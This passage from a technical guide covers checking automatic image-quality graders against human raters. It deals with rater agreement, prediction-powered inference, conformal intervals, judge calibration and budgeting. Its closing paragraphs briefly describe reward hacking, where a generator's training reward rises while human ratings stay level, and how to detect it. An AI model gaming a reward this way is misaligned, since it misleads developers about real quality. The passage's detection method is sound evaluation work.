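Wiles and colleagues compared four forms of human judgment: rating an image from 1 to 5, marking each word of the prompt as matched or not, answering a list of detailed questions, and choosing between two images. Alphas ranged from 0.66 to 0.82 for marking words, depending on the generator and prompt set, but only from 0.39 to 0.60 for choosing between images. Otani and colleagues had expected comparisons to be more consistent. The values for comparisons may be low because two generators' images for the same prompt are often about equally good.

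On one prompt set, whether Imagen or Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out ahead depended on the form. Marking words and rating from 1 to 5 put one model ahead, while direct comparison and the detailed questions put the other ahead. All four differences were statistically significant, so a larger sample would not have resolved the disagreement. The forms measure different things, and a tester should choose the one closest to what the automatic score is supposed to measure.

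The forms also give different results for individual pairs of images. Even on the prompts with consistent ratings, scores from any of the three single-image forms predicted people's direct choices only about 71% of the time. A grader that matches 75% of direct choices may therefore do as well as people's own ratings.

### Mistakes by the raters

When the grader is rarely wrong, raters' mistakes can outnumber the grader's. Suppose the true error rate is 4% and each rater misjudges 10% of images at random. A single rater would report an error rate of 0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.1 = 13.2%, more than three times the true rate, and inspecting more images would not help. If three raters make independent mistakes, their majority verdict is wrong on 2.8% of images, and the reported rate falls to 6.6%. It's therefore worth rechecking every apparent mistake by the grader, as well as a random sample of images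 where the raters agreed with it.

Inattentive raters can also hide real differences. Otani and colleagues recruited crowdworkers under several entry requirements. Workers who only had to be adults with a long record of approved tasks took a median of 12 seconds per task, and their agreement on realism (alpha) was 0.11. Workers with the platform's "Master" status took a median of 25 seconds and reached 0.53. The first group rated real photographs 0.97 points above Stable Diffusion's images for realism, about half the 1.93-point gap in the second group's ratings.

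### Running a spot-check

Raters shouldn't know the automatic score, which generator made the image or why the tester picked it. *TextCanvasBench* hid the scores, the generators' names and the other raters' marks, and showed the images in random order. If a spot-check includes both random and suspicious images, the tester should mix them in one queue and keep a private record of which is which. It also helps to show each rater the options in a different order and to lock the first answer before a second screen adds a reference picture, as Vu and colleagues did.

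A tester can check raters' attention by including a few images with obviously wrong prompts, to see whether raters read the text, and a few repeated images, to see whether they rate the same image consistently. The tester should decide before the study how many failed checks exclude a rater. Otani and colleagues suggest removing raters who agree poorly with the rest, but this automatically raises the agreement figure and may remove the one person who noticed a subtle fault. A tester who does this should report the agreement before and after the removal.

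Three raters per image is common and a reasonable start, with two more added when they disagree. Eldesokey and colleagues found that agreement stabilised at four to five raters with the better answer formats, while 1-to-5 ratings of artefacts remained unstable even with six. Otani and colleagues collected 60 ratings per image. When they drew a few of these at random, Stable Diffusion's images sometimes scored higher than real photographs for matching the caption, although the photographs scored higher on the full set.

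A published spot-check should include:

- how the tester drew the images, with the size of each stratum and the number inspected
- the exact question, the answer labels and the instructions
- the number of raters, how the tester recruited and paid them, and any exclusions
- the number of ratings per image, the agreement between raters and the share of "unsure" answers
- every individual rating, so that others can recalculate the results.

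### People like gloss too

People also respond to gloss and style, so their ratings in a spot-check may have the same bias as the grader's scores. Wiles and colleagues describe a picture of a giraffe in a field that matched its prompt perfectly, but one of three raters marked it down, perhaps because it was in black and white. This bias is a problem only when the score is supposed to measure something narrower than what people like.

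Asking raters a narrower question reduces their bias but doesn't remove it. In Mannering and colleagues' study of attractive faces, people's rankings were less biased when they were asked about fidelity than about aesthetic preference. Roy and colleagues told raters to judge only whether each image satisfied the details in the prompt, and let them declare a tie. Raters' taste probably affects their answers less when they mark words or paint over faults than when they give an overall rating.

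A tester can also measure the bias by running a harmless-change test on the raters. Some raters see the original images, others see copies with a filter that warms the colours and increases the contrast, and both groups answer the same narrow question. If the filter raises the grader's scores but not the human ratings, the spot-check can expose the grader's bias. If it raises both, human ratings can't serve as the reference for that bias, and the tester should rely on how much the grader's score changes between the original and the filtered copy.

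Another control is to ask a general question instead of one about a specific criterion. When Vu and colleagues asked six automatic judges only which output was "better overall", the judges kept 86 to 97% of their accuracy. They may have been ignoring the criterion when it was named, or the output that was best on it may usually have been the best overall. The same control would work on human raters, preferably with pairs in which the more polished image breaks the prompt, so that the two questions have different right answers.

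## Combining human labels with automatic scores, and dividing a budget

A human spot-check of 100 images gives an unbiased but imprecise average, while an automatic grader's scores for 5,000 images give a precise average that may be wrong because the grader is too generous or too strict. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (Hofer, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with made-up data about a question-answering system whose answers people would accept 73.3% of the time. A sample of 100 human labels placed the rate between 65% and 82%, while 5,000 automatic labels gave a much narrower range around 70% that all but ruled out the true value. Prediction-powered inference combines the two kinds of label, using a basic calculation that statisticians already knew as the difference estimator.

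### The grader's mean plus a correction

Let fⱼ be the grader's score for image j and yᵢ the human rating of image i, on the same scale. With N graded images and n labelled ones, the estimate of the mean human rating is

m = (1/N) × Σ fⱼ + (1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)

Suppose the grader's mean score over 5,000 images is 3.90 on a scale from 1 to 5. On 100 labelled images, people's scores average 3.65 and the grader's average 3.95. The grader's scores on these images are 0.30 points too high on average, and subtracting that from 3.90 gives an estimate of 3.60.

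On average, the correction equals the true human mean minus the grader's mean, so the grader's mean cancels out. The estimate is therefore unbiased, however poor the grader, if the labelled images are a random sample of the images being evaluated. Images picked because they looked suspicious aren't a random sample, so the tester can use their labels only by weighting them as in a stratified spot-check. The correction can't remove a bias that the raters share with the grader.

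If the labelled images are separate from the N graded ones, the variances of the two parts add up:

Var(m) = σ_f²/N + σ_d²/n

Here σ_f is the standard deviation of the grader's scores and σ_d that of the gap between human rating and score. Suppose that human ratings have a standard deviation of 1.0, the grader's scores 0.9 and the gaps 0.6. With 100 labels and 5,000 graded images,

Var(m) = 0.81/5,000 + 0.36/100 = 0.00376

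The standard error is 0.061, compared with 1.0/√100 = 0.10 for the labels alone. Matching that precision without the grader would take 1/0.00376, or about 266, labels. The 95% interval is 3.48 to 3.72, compared with 3.45 to 3.85 for the labels alone. The result hardly changes if the 100 labelled images are among the 5,000.

The labels contribute 96% of the remaining variance. Grading another 5,000 images would leave the standard error at 0.061, but labelling another 100 would lower it to 0.044.

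### When the grader adds nothing

The variance of the gap depends on the correlation ρ between scores and ratings:

σ_d² = σ_y² + σ_f² − 2ρσ_yσ_f

A gap of 0.6 implies a correlation of 0.81, so the grader in this example is unusually good. When N is large, the combined estimate is more precise than one from the labels alone only if ρ is greater than σ_f/(2σ_y), which is 0.45 here.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, avoid this loss by giving the grader a weight λ:

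m_λ = (1/n) × Σ yᵢ + λ × [(1/N) × Σ fⱼ − (1/n) × Σ fᵢ]

With λ = 1 this is the original estimate, and with λ = 0 it ignores the grader. The weight that minimises the variance, and the variance it gives, are

λ = ρσ_y / [σ_f × (1 + n/N)]

Var(m_λ) = (σ_y²/n) × [1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)]

The table applies these formulas to the same 100 labels and 5,000 graded images.

| Correlation | Standard error, unweighted | Equivalent labels | Best weight λ | Standard error, weighted | Equivalent labels |
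|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.061 | 266 | 0.88 | 0.060 | 275 |
| 0.60 | 0.086 | 134 | 0.65 | 0.080 | 155 |
| 0.30 | 0.113 | 78 | 0.33 | 0.095 | 110 |
| 0 | 0.135 | 55 | 0 | 0.100 | 100 |

A grader with a correlation of 0.6 is therefore worth about 55 extra labels, which is useful but far from enough to replace human raters.

Angelopoulos and colleagues' claim that their intervals "always improve on classical intervals" holds only for large samples. With few labels, estimating λ from those same labels adds error. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed data and a very large N, weighting beats the labels alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is 0.10 with 100 labels and 0.24 with 20, so most usable graders exceed it. A useless grader raises the variance by about 1% with 100 labels and 5% with 20.

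A more serious problem is that if the tester uses the same labels to choose λ and to calculate the error, the interval is always narrower than the one from labels alone, even when the estimate is worse. In a test by Mani and colleagues with 20 labels and a correlation of 0.81, these intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. To fix this with cross-fitting, the tester splits the labels in half, estimates λ on each half, applies it to the other half and averages the two results. Cross-fitting needs a slightly higher correlation, 0.14 with 100 labels.

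Even a paper that compares its judge with people may not supply the spread of the gap. *GRADE* (2026), a benchmark for image edits that require subject knowledge, reports the mean absolute gap between judges and experts on a scale from 0 to 1, along with a standard deviation. For GPT-5's consistency ratings, these are 0.168 and 0.439. They can't both describe the same gaps, because gaps of at most 1 with a mean absolute size of 0.168 have a standard deviation of at most √0.168, or about 0.41. A tester should calculate σ_d from labels for the actual task.

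For a judge that gives yes/no verdicts, Hofer and colleagues propose a different estimate, based on the chain rule of probability:

P(accept) = P(accept | pass) × P(pass) + P(accept | fail) × P(fail)

Suppose the automatic judge passes 66% of 5,000 images. In the labelled sample, people accept 90% of the images the judge passed and 30% of those it failed. The estimated share of all 5,000 images that people would accept is then 0.9 × 0.66 + 0.3 × 0.34 = 69.6%. This calculation gives the judge's pass rate a weight of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The weight would be zero if people accepted passed and failed images at the same rate.

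Their Bayesian method draws thousands of plausible values for each of these rates, combines them and takes the interval from the results. For the plain difference estimate, the intervals are nearly the same as the classical ones, but the Bayesian method lets a tester build a new estimate without deriving a variance formula.

### Why matching the scale doesn't repair the order

Some benchmarks instead rescale the judge's scores so that they have the same mean and spread as human ratings. Agrawal, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TECCI*, do this for a benchmark of 7,550 image-editing tasks. Five people rated each edit in a subset of 1,315 tasks, and a Gemini 3 Flash judge rated the edits in all of them. If people's ratings have mean μ_H and standard deviation σ_H, and the judge's have μ_J and σ_J, a score s becomes

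s′ = μ_H + (s − μ_J) × σ_H/σ_J

Matching the mean and standard deviation of the judge's scores to those of people's scores is a linear change with a positive slope, so it can't change the order of two images or the judge's correlation with people. Suppose the judge's scores have a mean of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and people's scores have a mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 1.0. The judge gives one image 4.7 and another 4.2, but people prefer the second. After matching, the scores are 4.6 and 3.6, so the order is still wrong and the gap has doubled.

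The stretch is also too strong for predicting human ratings, because matching the spread leaves out the correlation ρ. The best linear prediction uses the slope ρσ_H/σ_J, which pulls scores towards the mean when the correlation is imperfect.

In TECCI, an edit succeeds at following the instruction if its average rating is at least 4.5 out of 5. The table shows the success rates after matching.

| Editing model | People, 1,315 tasks | Judge, 7,550 tasks | Difference, in points |
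|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Pro | 46.9% | 60.1% | 13.2 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 46.0% | 59.5% | 13.5 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 45.6% | 65.9% | 20.3 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 42.0% | 55.4% | 13.4 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 41.4% | 54.3% | 12.9 |

The judge's rates are still much higher, since two sets of scores can have the same mean and spread but different shares above 4.5. The judge also ranks Nano Banana 2 first, while people rank it third. People rated only a subset, but the same difference in ranking appears among the tasks whose instructions Gemini wrote, which make up 93% of the benchmark. People's top three are within 1.3 points of each other, so their order is also uncertain, but the judge's extra 7 points for Nano Banana 2 are harder to dismiss.

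Prediction-powered inference can remove an advantage that the judge gives to one model, but only if the tester calculates the correction separately for each model instead of once for all of them. Agrawal and colleagues already have the labels to do this, with 1,315 rated edits per model.

They also report that the judge matches people's overall verdicts 74.7% of the time. An edit passes overall only if it scores at least 4.5 on all three criteria, and on average about 17% do. If the 74.7% is plain agreement on which edits pass, a judge that failed every edit would score about 83%. Agreement on single criteria is better evidence. There, Krippendorff's alpha between the judge and people is 0.52 to 0.61, about the same as among the people themselves.

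### Rankings for each kind of prompt

Prediction-powered inference needs enough human labels for each average it corrects, so ranking generators separately for each type of prompt soon requires many labels. In *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026) use automatic scores to learn the similarities among prompts and among generators, and human labels only to learn what people value.

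Their model gives generator m a strength on prompt p in the eyes of rater r:

Ψ(m, p, r) = Σ Θ(m, l) × A(p, l) × Γ(r, l)

The sum runs over ten hidden skills l. Θ is how good the generator is at the skill, A is how much the prompt requires it and Γ is how much weight the rater gives it. This is a tensor factorisation, because it breaks a three-way table of generators, prompts and raters into three smaller ones. The probability that a rater prefers one image over another depends on the difference between the two generators' strengths.

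The researchers first estimate the generators' skills and the prompts' demands from automatic ratings alone. They then hold those estimates fixed and use the human labels to estimate only the cut-off points between answers and how much people care about each skill. A few hundred labels can therefore inform the results for a thousand prompts.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested this on about 1,000 prompts from Gecko, the benchmark by Wiles and colleagues, with four generators and roughly 18,000 human comparisons. Eight raters based on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite supplied the automatic ratings. Four used checklists to rate single images, four compared pairs of images, and each rated every input eight times. With 10% of the human labels, fewer than two per prompt, the method could distinguish generators within some categories. Imagen was significantly worse than Stable Diffusion XL in the "additive"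 category, but the data showed no clear difference between them on compositional language. Imagen also tended to beat Muse at drawing text, while many of the prompts on which Muse did better involved counting.

The method predicted held-out human choices better than models using only human labels at every label budget, though on Gecko one of those models also did well once it had enough labels. Unlike prediction-powered inference, the method can be biased if ten skills don't describe the data well. Its standard intervals are also computed as if the first-stage results were exact, so they can be too narrow when there are many human labels. In simulations, judges with a common bias did little harm as long as the panel was diverse. The method did worse when the judges were near-copies of each other and disagreed with people, a weakness that correlated second scorers share.

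### Decisions on single images

An accurate average doesn't make single scores accurate. If the gaps in the earlier example follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.6, the middle 90% of them span about 2 points on a five-point scale.

Conformal prediction measures this range without assuming a normal distribution. In the simplest version, the tester takes 100 labelled images, finds the absolute difference between each score and the human rating, and sorts the differences. The 91st smallest becomes the margin on either side of every new score. On average, at least 90% of these intervals will contain the human rating, as long as the new images come from the same source as the labelled ones.

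*VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) uses a more refined version, which takes the judge's probability for each score from 1 to 5. The judges rated written answers and captions about images, not the images themselves. The table gives some results for LLaVA-Critic-7B. An interval that covers the whole scale has a width of 4.

| Source of the images or captions | Correlation with people | Width of 90% interval |
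|---|---|---|
| Captions (Polaris) | 0.906 | 0.68 |
| Aesthetics (AesBench) | 0.402 | 2.08 |
| Charts (ChartQA) | 0.507 | 3.08 |
| AI-generated images (DiffusionDB) | 0.089 | 3.41 |
| Infographics (InfographicsVQA) | 0.411 | 3.50 |

Charts illustrate the paper's title because their correlation is the highest of the 14 tasks in the main benchmark, but their interval covers three quarters of the scale. Even a correlation of 0.507 is modest, and on AI-generated images the judge could neither rank nor score.

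Some of the intervals' width comes from the human ratings. Only one person rated each answer in the main benchmark, while several people rated each Polaris caption. An interval based on a single rating has to cover that rater's quirks as well as the judge's errors, so a tester can narrow it by collecting better labels. Combining the probabilities of three judges gave wider intervals, with an average width of 3.14 compared with 2.85 for Gemini 2.5 Flash alone.

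The 90% coverage is an average over all images, and coverage can be lower for the images that matter most. For answers that people gave the lowest rating, it fell to 88.9%, and all three judges overrated those answers by 0.9 to 2.0 points. Training a generator breaks the condition that new images come from the same source, so a developer has to recalculate the margin on its latest outputs.

When the judge chooses between two images, the equivalent of an interval is its confidence in the choice. A developer can accept confident choices and defer the rest to people. If p is the probability that the judge is right, L the cost of a wrong choice and c the cost of a reliable human decision, deferring pays when

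(1 − p) × L > c

With c = $0.30 and L = $2, people should decide whenever p is below 85%. The rule works only if the judge is calibrated, meaning that its choices with 85% confidence are right about 85% of the time. If its choices with 95% confidence are right only 80% of the time, following the rule saves $0.30 on each of them but leads to an expected loss of $0.40.

Slyman, Tanjim and colleagues, in *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*, improve calibration by asking GPT-4o the same question in several wordings. They learn a weight for each wording from a few human choices. The weights depend on the kind of image, because a prompt that suits photographs may not suit abstract art. If z is a group of similar images and a is a wording, the probability of answer y for image pair x is

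p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) × Σ w(z, a) × p(y | x, a)

The next table gives results on the HPSv2 preference data with ten wordings and 20 human choices. Calibration error is the average difference between the judge's confidence and its accuracy, so 0.10 means the two differ by 10 percentage points.

| Method | Requests per pair | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wording at random | 1 | 0.260 | 66.7% |
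| Wording with the best accuracy on the 20 choices | 1 | 0.127 | 81.2% |
| Plain average of ten wordings | 10 | 0.142 | 80.4% |
| Weighted average, same weights for all images | 10 | 0.114 | 81.0% |
| Weighted average, weights by image group | 10 | 0.091 | 82.0% |

Picking the single best wording gives most of the gain in accuracy with one request instead of ten. The full method is worth the extra requests mainly when confidence decides which pairs people will see. Even then, it is overconfident on pairs that should have no winner. Its confidence on those pairs averaged 70.5%, when the ideal is 50%, compared with 65.6% for the plain average and 83.1% for the best single wording.

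Deferral produces labels only for pairs that were hard for the judge, so a developer who also wants an unbiased average needs a separate random sample.

### What each check costs

*Cost Savings from Automatic Quality Assessment of Generated Images* (Giro-i-Nieto, Andreou and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of one call to Amazon's Nova Pro model, with 3,000 input and 300 output tokens, at $0.00041, and the cost of one human classification task at $0.012, the suggested price on Amazon's labelling service.

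The human price of $0.012 per task is too low for careful work. The more attentive crowdworkers in the study by Otani and colleagues took 25 seconds per task, so they would earn $1.73 an hour at that price. At $15 an hour, a 25-second rating costs about $0.10. The table shows the 2025 prices next to more cautious planning prices of $0.10 per rating and $0.004 per model call. The model price allows for a judge about ten times as expensive. Both planning prices are assumptions that a tester should replace with actual quotes.

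| Check | Work per image | 2025 prices | Planning prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score, or one score from a second scorer | 1 call | $0.0004 | $0.004 |
| k crops, with k = 8 | 8 calls | $0.0033 | $0.032 |
| Four altered copies scored twice, original scored again | 9 calls | $0.0037 | $0.036 |
| Human label for one question | 3 ratings | $0.036 | $0.30 |

A human label costs as much as 75 to 90 calls at either set of prices. An embedding metric run on the developer's own hardware costs even less than a call, so with CLIPScore the number of crops hardly affects the budget. TECCI used 188,750 judge calls, five for each edit, which would still cost $77 at the 2025 price and $755 at the planning price.

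Automatic scores can also save money by deciding which images people need to check. Giro-i-Nieto and colleagues generated backgrounds for product photographs and wanted only images without defects. Let y be the share of generated images that pass both the automatic filter and the human check, and P the share of filtered images that pass the human check. The cost per good image is

C = (c_gen + c_auto)/y + c_human/P

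Generating an image cost $0.004, and a full human check cost about $0.50 because three people each answered 13 questions. A filter, which was a small model trained on labelled images, cost almost nothing to run. Without the filter, 18.7% of images were good, so getting 100 good images required 535 human checks and about $270. The filter passed 11.8% of images, and 40% of those were good, so getting 100 good images required 2,119 generated images, 250 human checks and about $133. The paper reports a saving of 51.61%.

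That figure is too uncertain to justify two decimals. The 40% comes from about 45 images that passed the filter, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 26% to 54%, and the saving could be anywhere from 23% to 64%. The test set also left out images on which the annotators disagreed. The filter discarded 79% of the good images, which is acceptable only because generating more was easy.

### Dividing $200 between the checks

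Suppose a developer has 5,000 images and $200 to spend at the planning prices. The best way to divide the budget depends on whether the developer will use the scores to rank generators or to train one.

| Use of the money | Ranking five generators | Checking a training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Score every image once | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Second scorer on every image | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Altered copies and repeats, 9 calls per image | 200 images, $7.20 | 500 images, $18.00 |
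| Eight crops | 200 images, $6.40 | 500 images, $16.00 |
| Paired test with damaged and harmless copies | none | 100 images, $21.60 |
| Human labels | 485 images, $145.50 | 340 images, $102.00 |
| Total | $199.10 | $197.60 |

For the ranking, each generator has made one image for each of 1,000 prompts. The developer draws 97 prompts at random and has people label all five images for each. Prediction-powered inference, run separately for each generator, then gives a standard error of

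√(0.36/97 + 0.81/1,000) = 0.067

if the spreads are the same as before. Treating two generators' errors as independent, the 95% margin for the difference between them is 0.19 points, compared with 0.28 from the labels alone. Spending everything except the first $20 on labels would lower the standard error only to 0.062, so the robustness checks cost little precision. The ranking needs no damage test because the labels already correct each generator's average, including for errors that the grader misses.

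Confidence intervals for the ranking should come from resampling whole prompts, keeping all five images for each prompt together. *TextCanvasBench* uses this method to compute intervals for the agreement between its human and automatic rankings.

The developer could make the averages more precise by collecting one rating each for three times as many images. Suppose disagreement between raters adds a variance of 0.30 to a single rating and therefore 0.10 to the average of three. The gap then has a variance of 0.56 with one rating and 0.36 with three. With 291 single ratings per generator, the standard error falls from 0.067 to 0.052. The developer should still collect three ratings for some of the images to measure how well people agree.

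For the training reward, the 5,000 images come from five points in the training run, with 1,000 from each. The highest-scoring images matter most, so at each point the developer runs the crop and altered-copy tests on the top 100 and collects 34 labels from that group and 34 from the rest. The paired test costs $1.60 in calls and $20 for one person to check all 200 copies, not counting the cost of making them.

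The average gap between human ratings and reward scores among the highest-scoring images is the figure to track. If the reward rises by 0.5 points while human ratings stay level, the gap widens by 0.5, which suggests reward hacking. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.6, an average over 34 labels has a standard error of 0.10, so a change of about 0.3 points between two stages of training would be distinguishable from noise.
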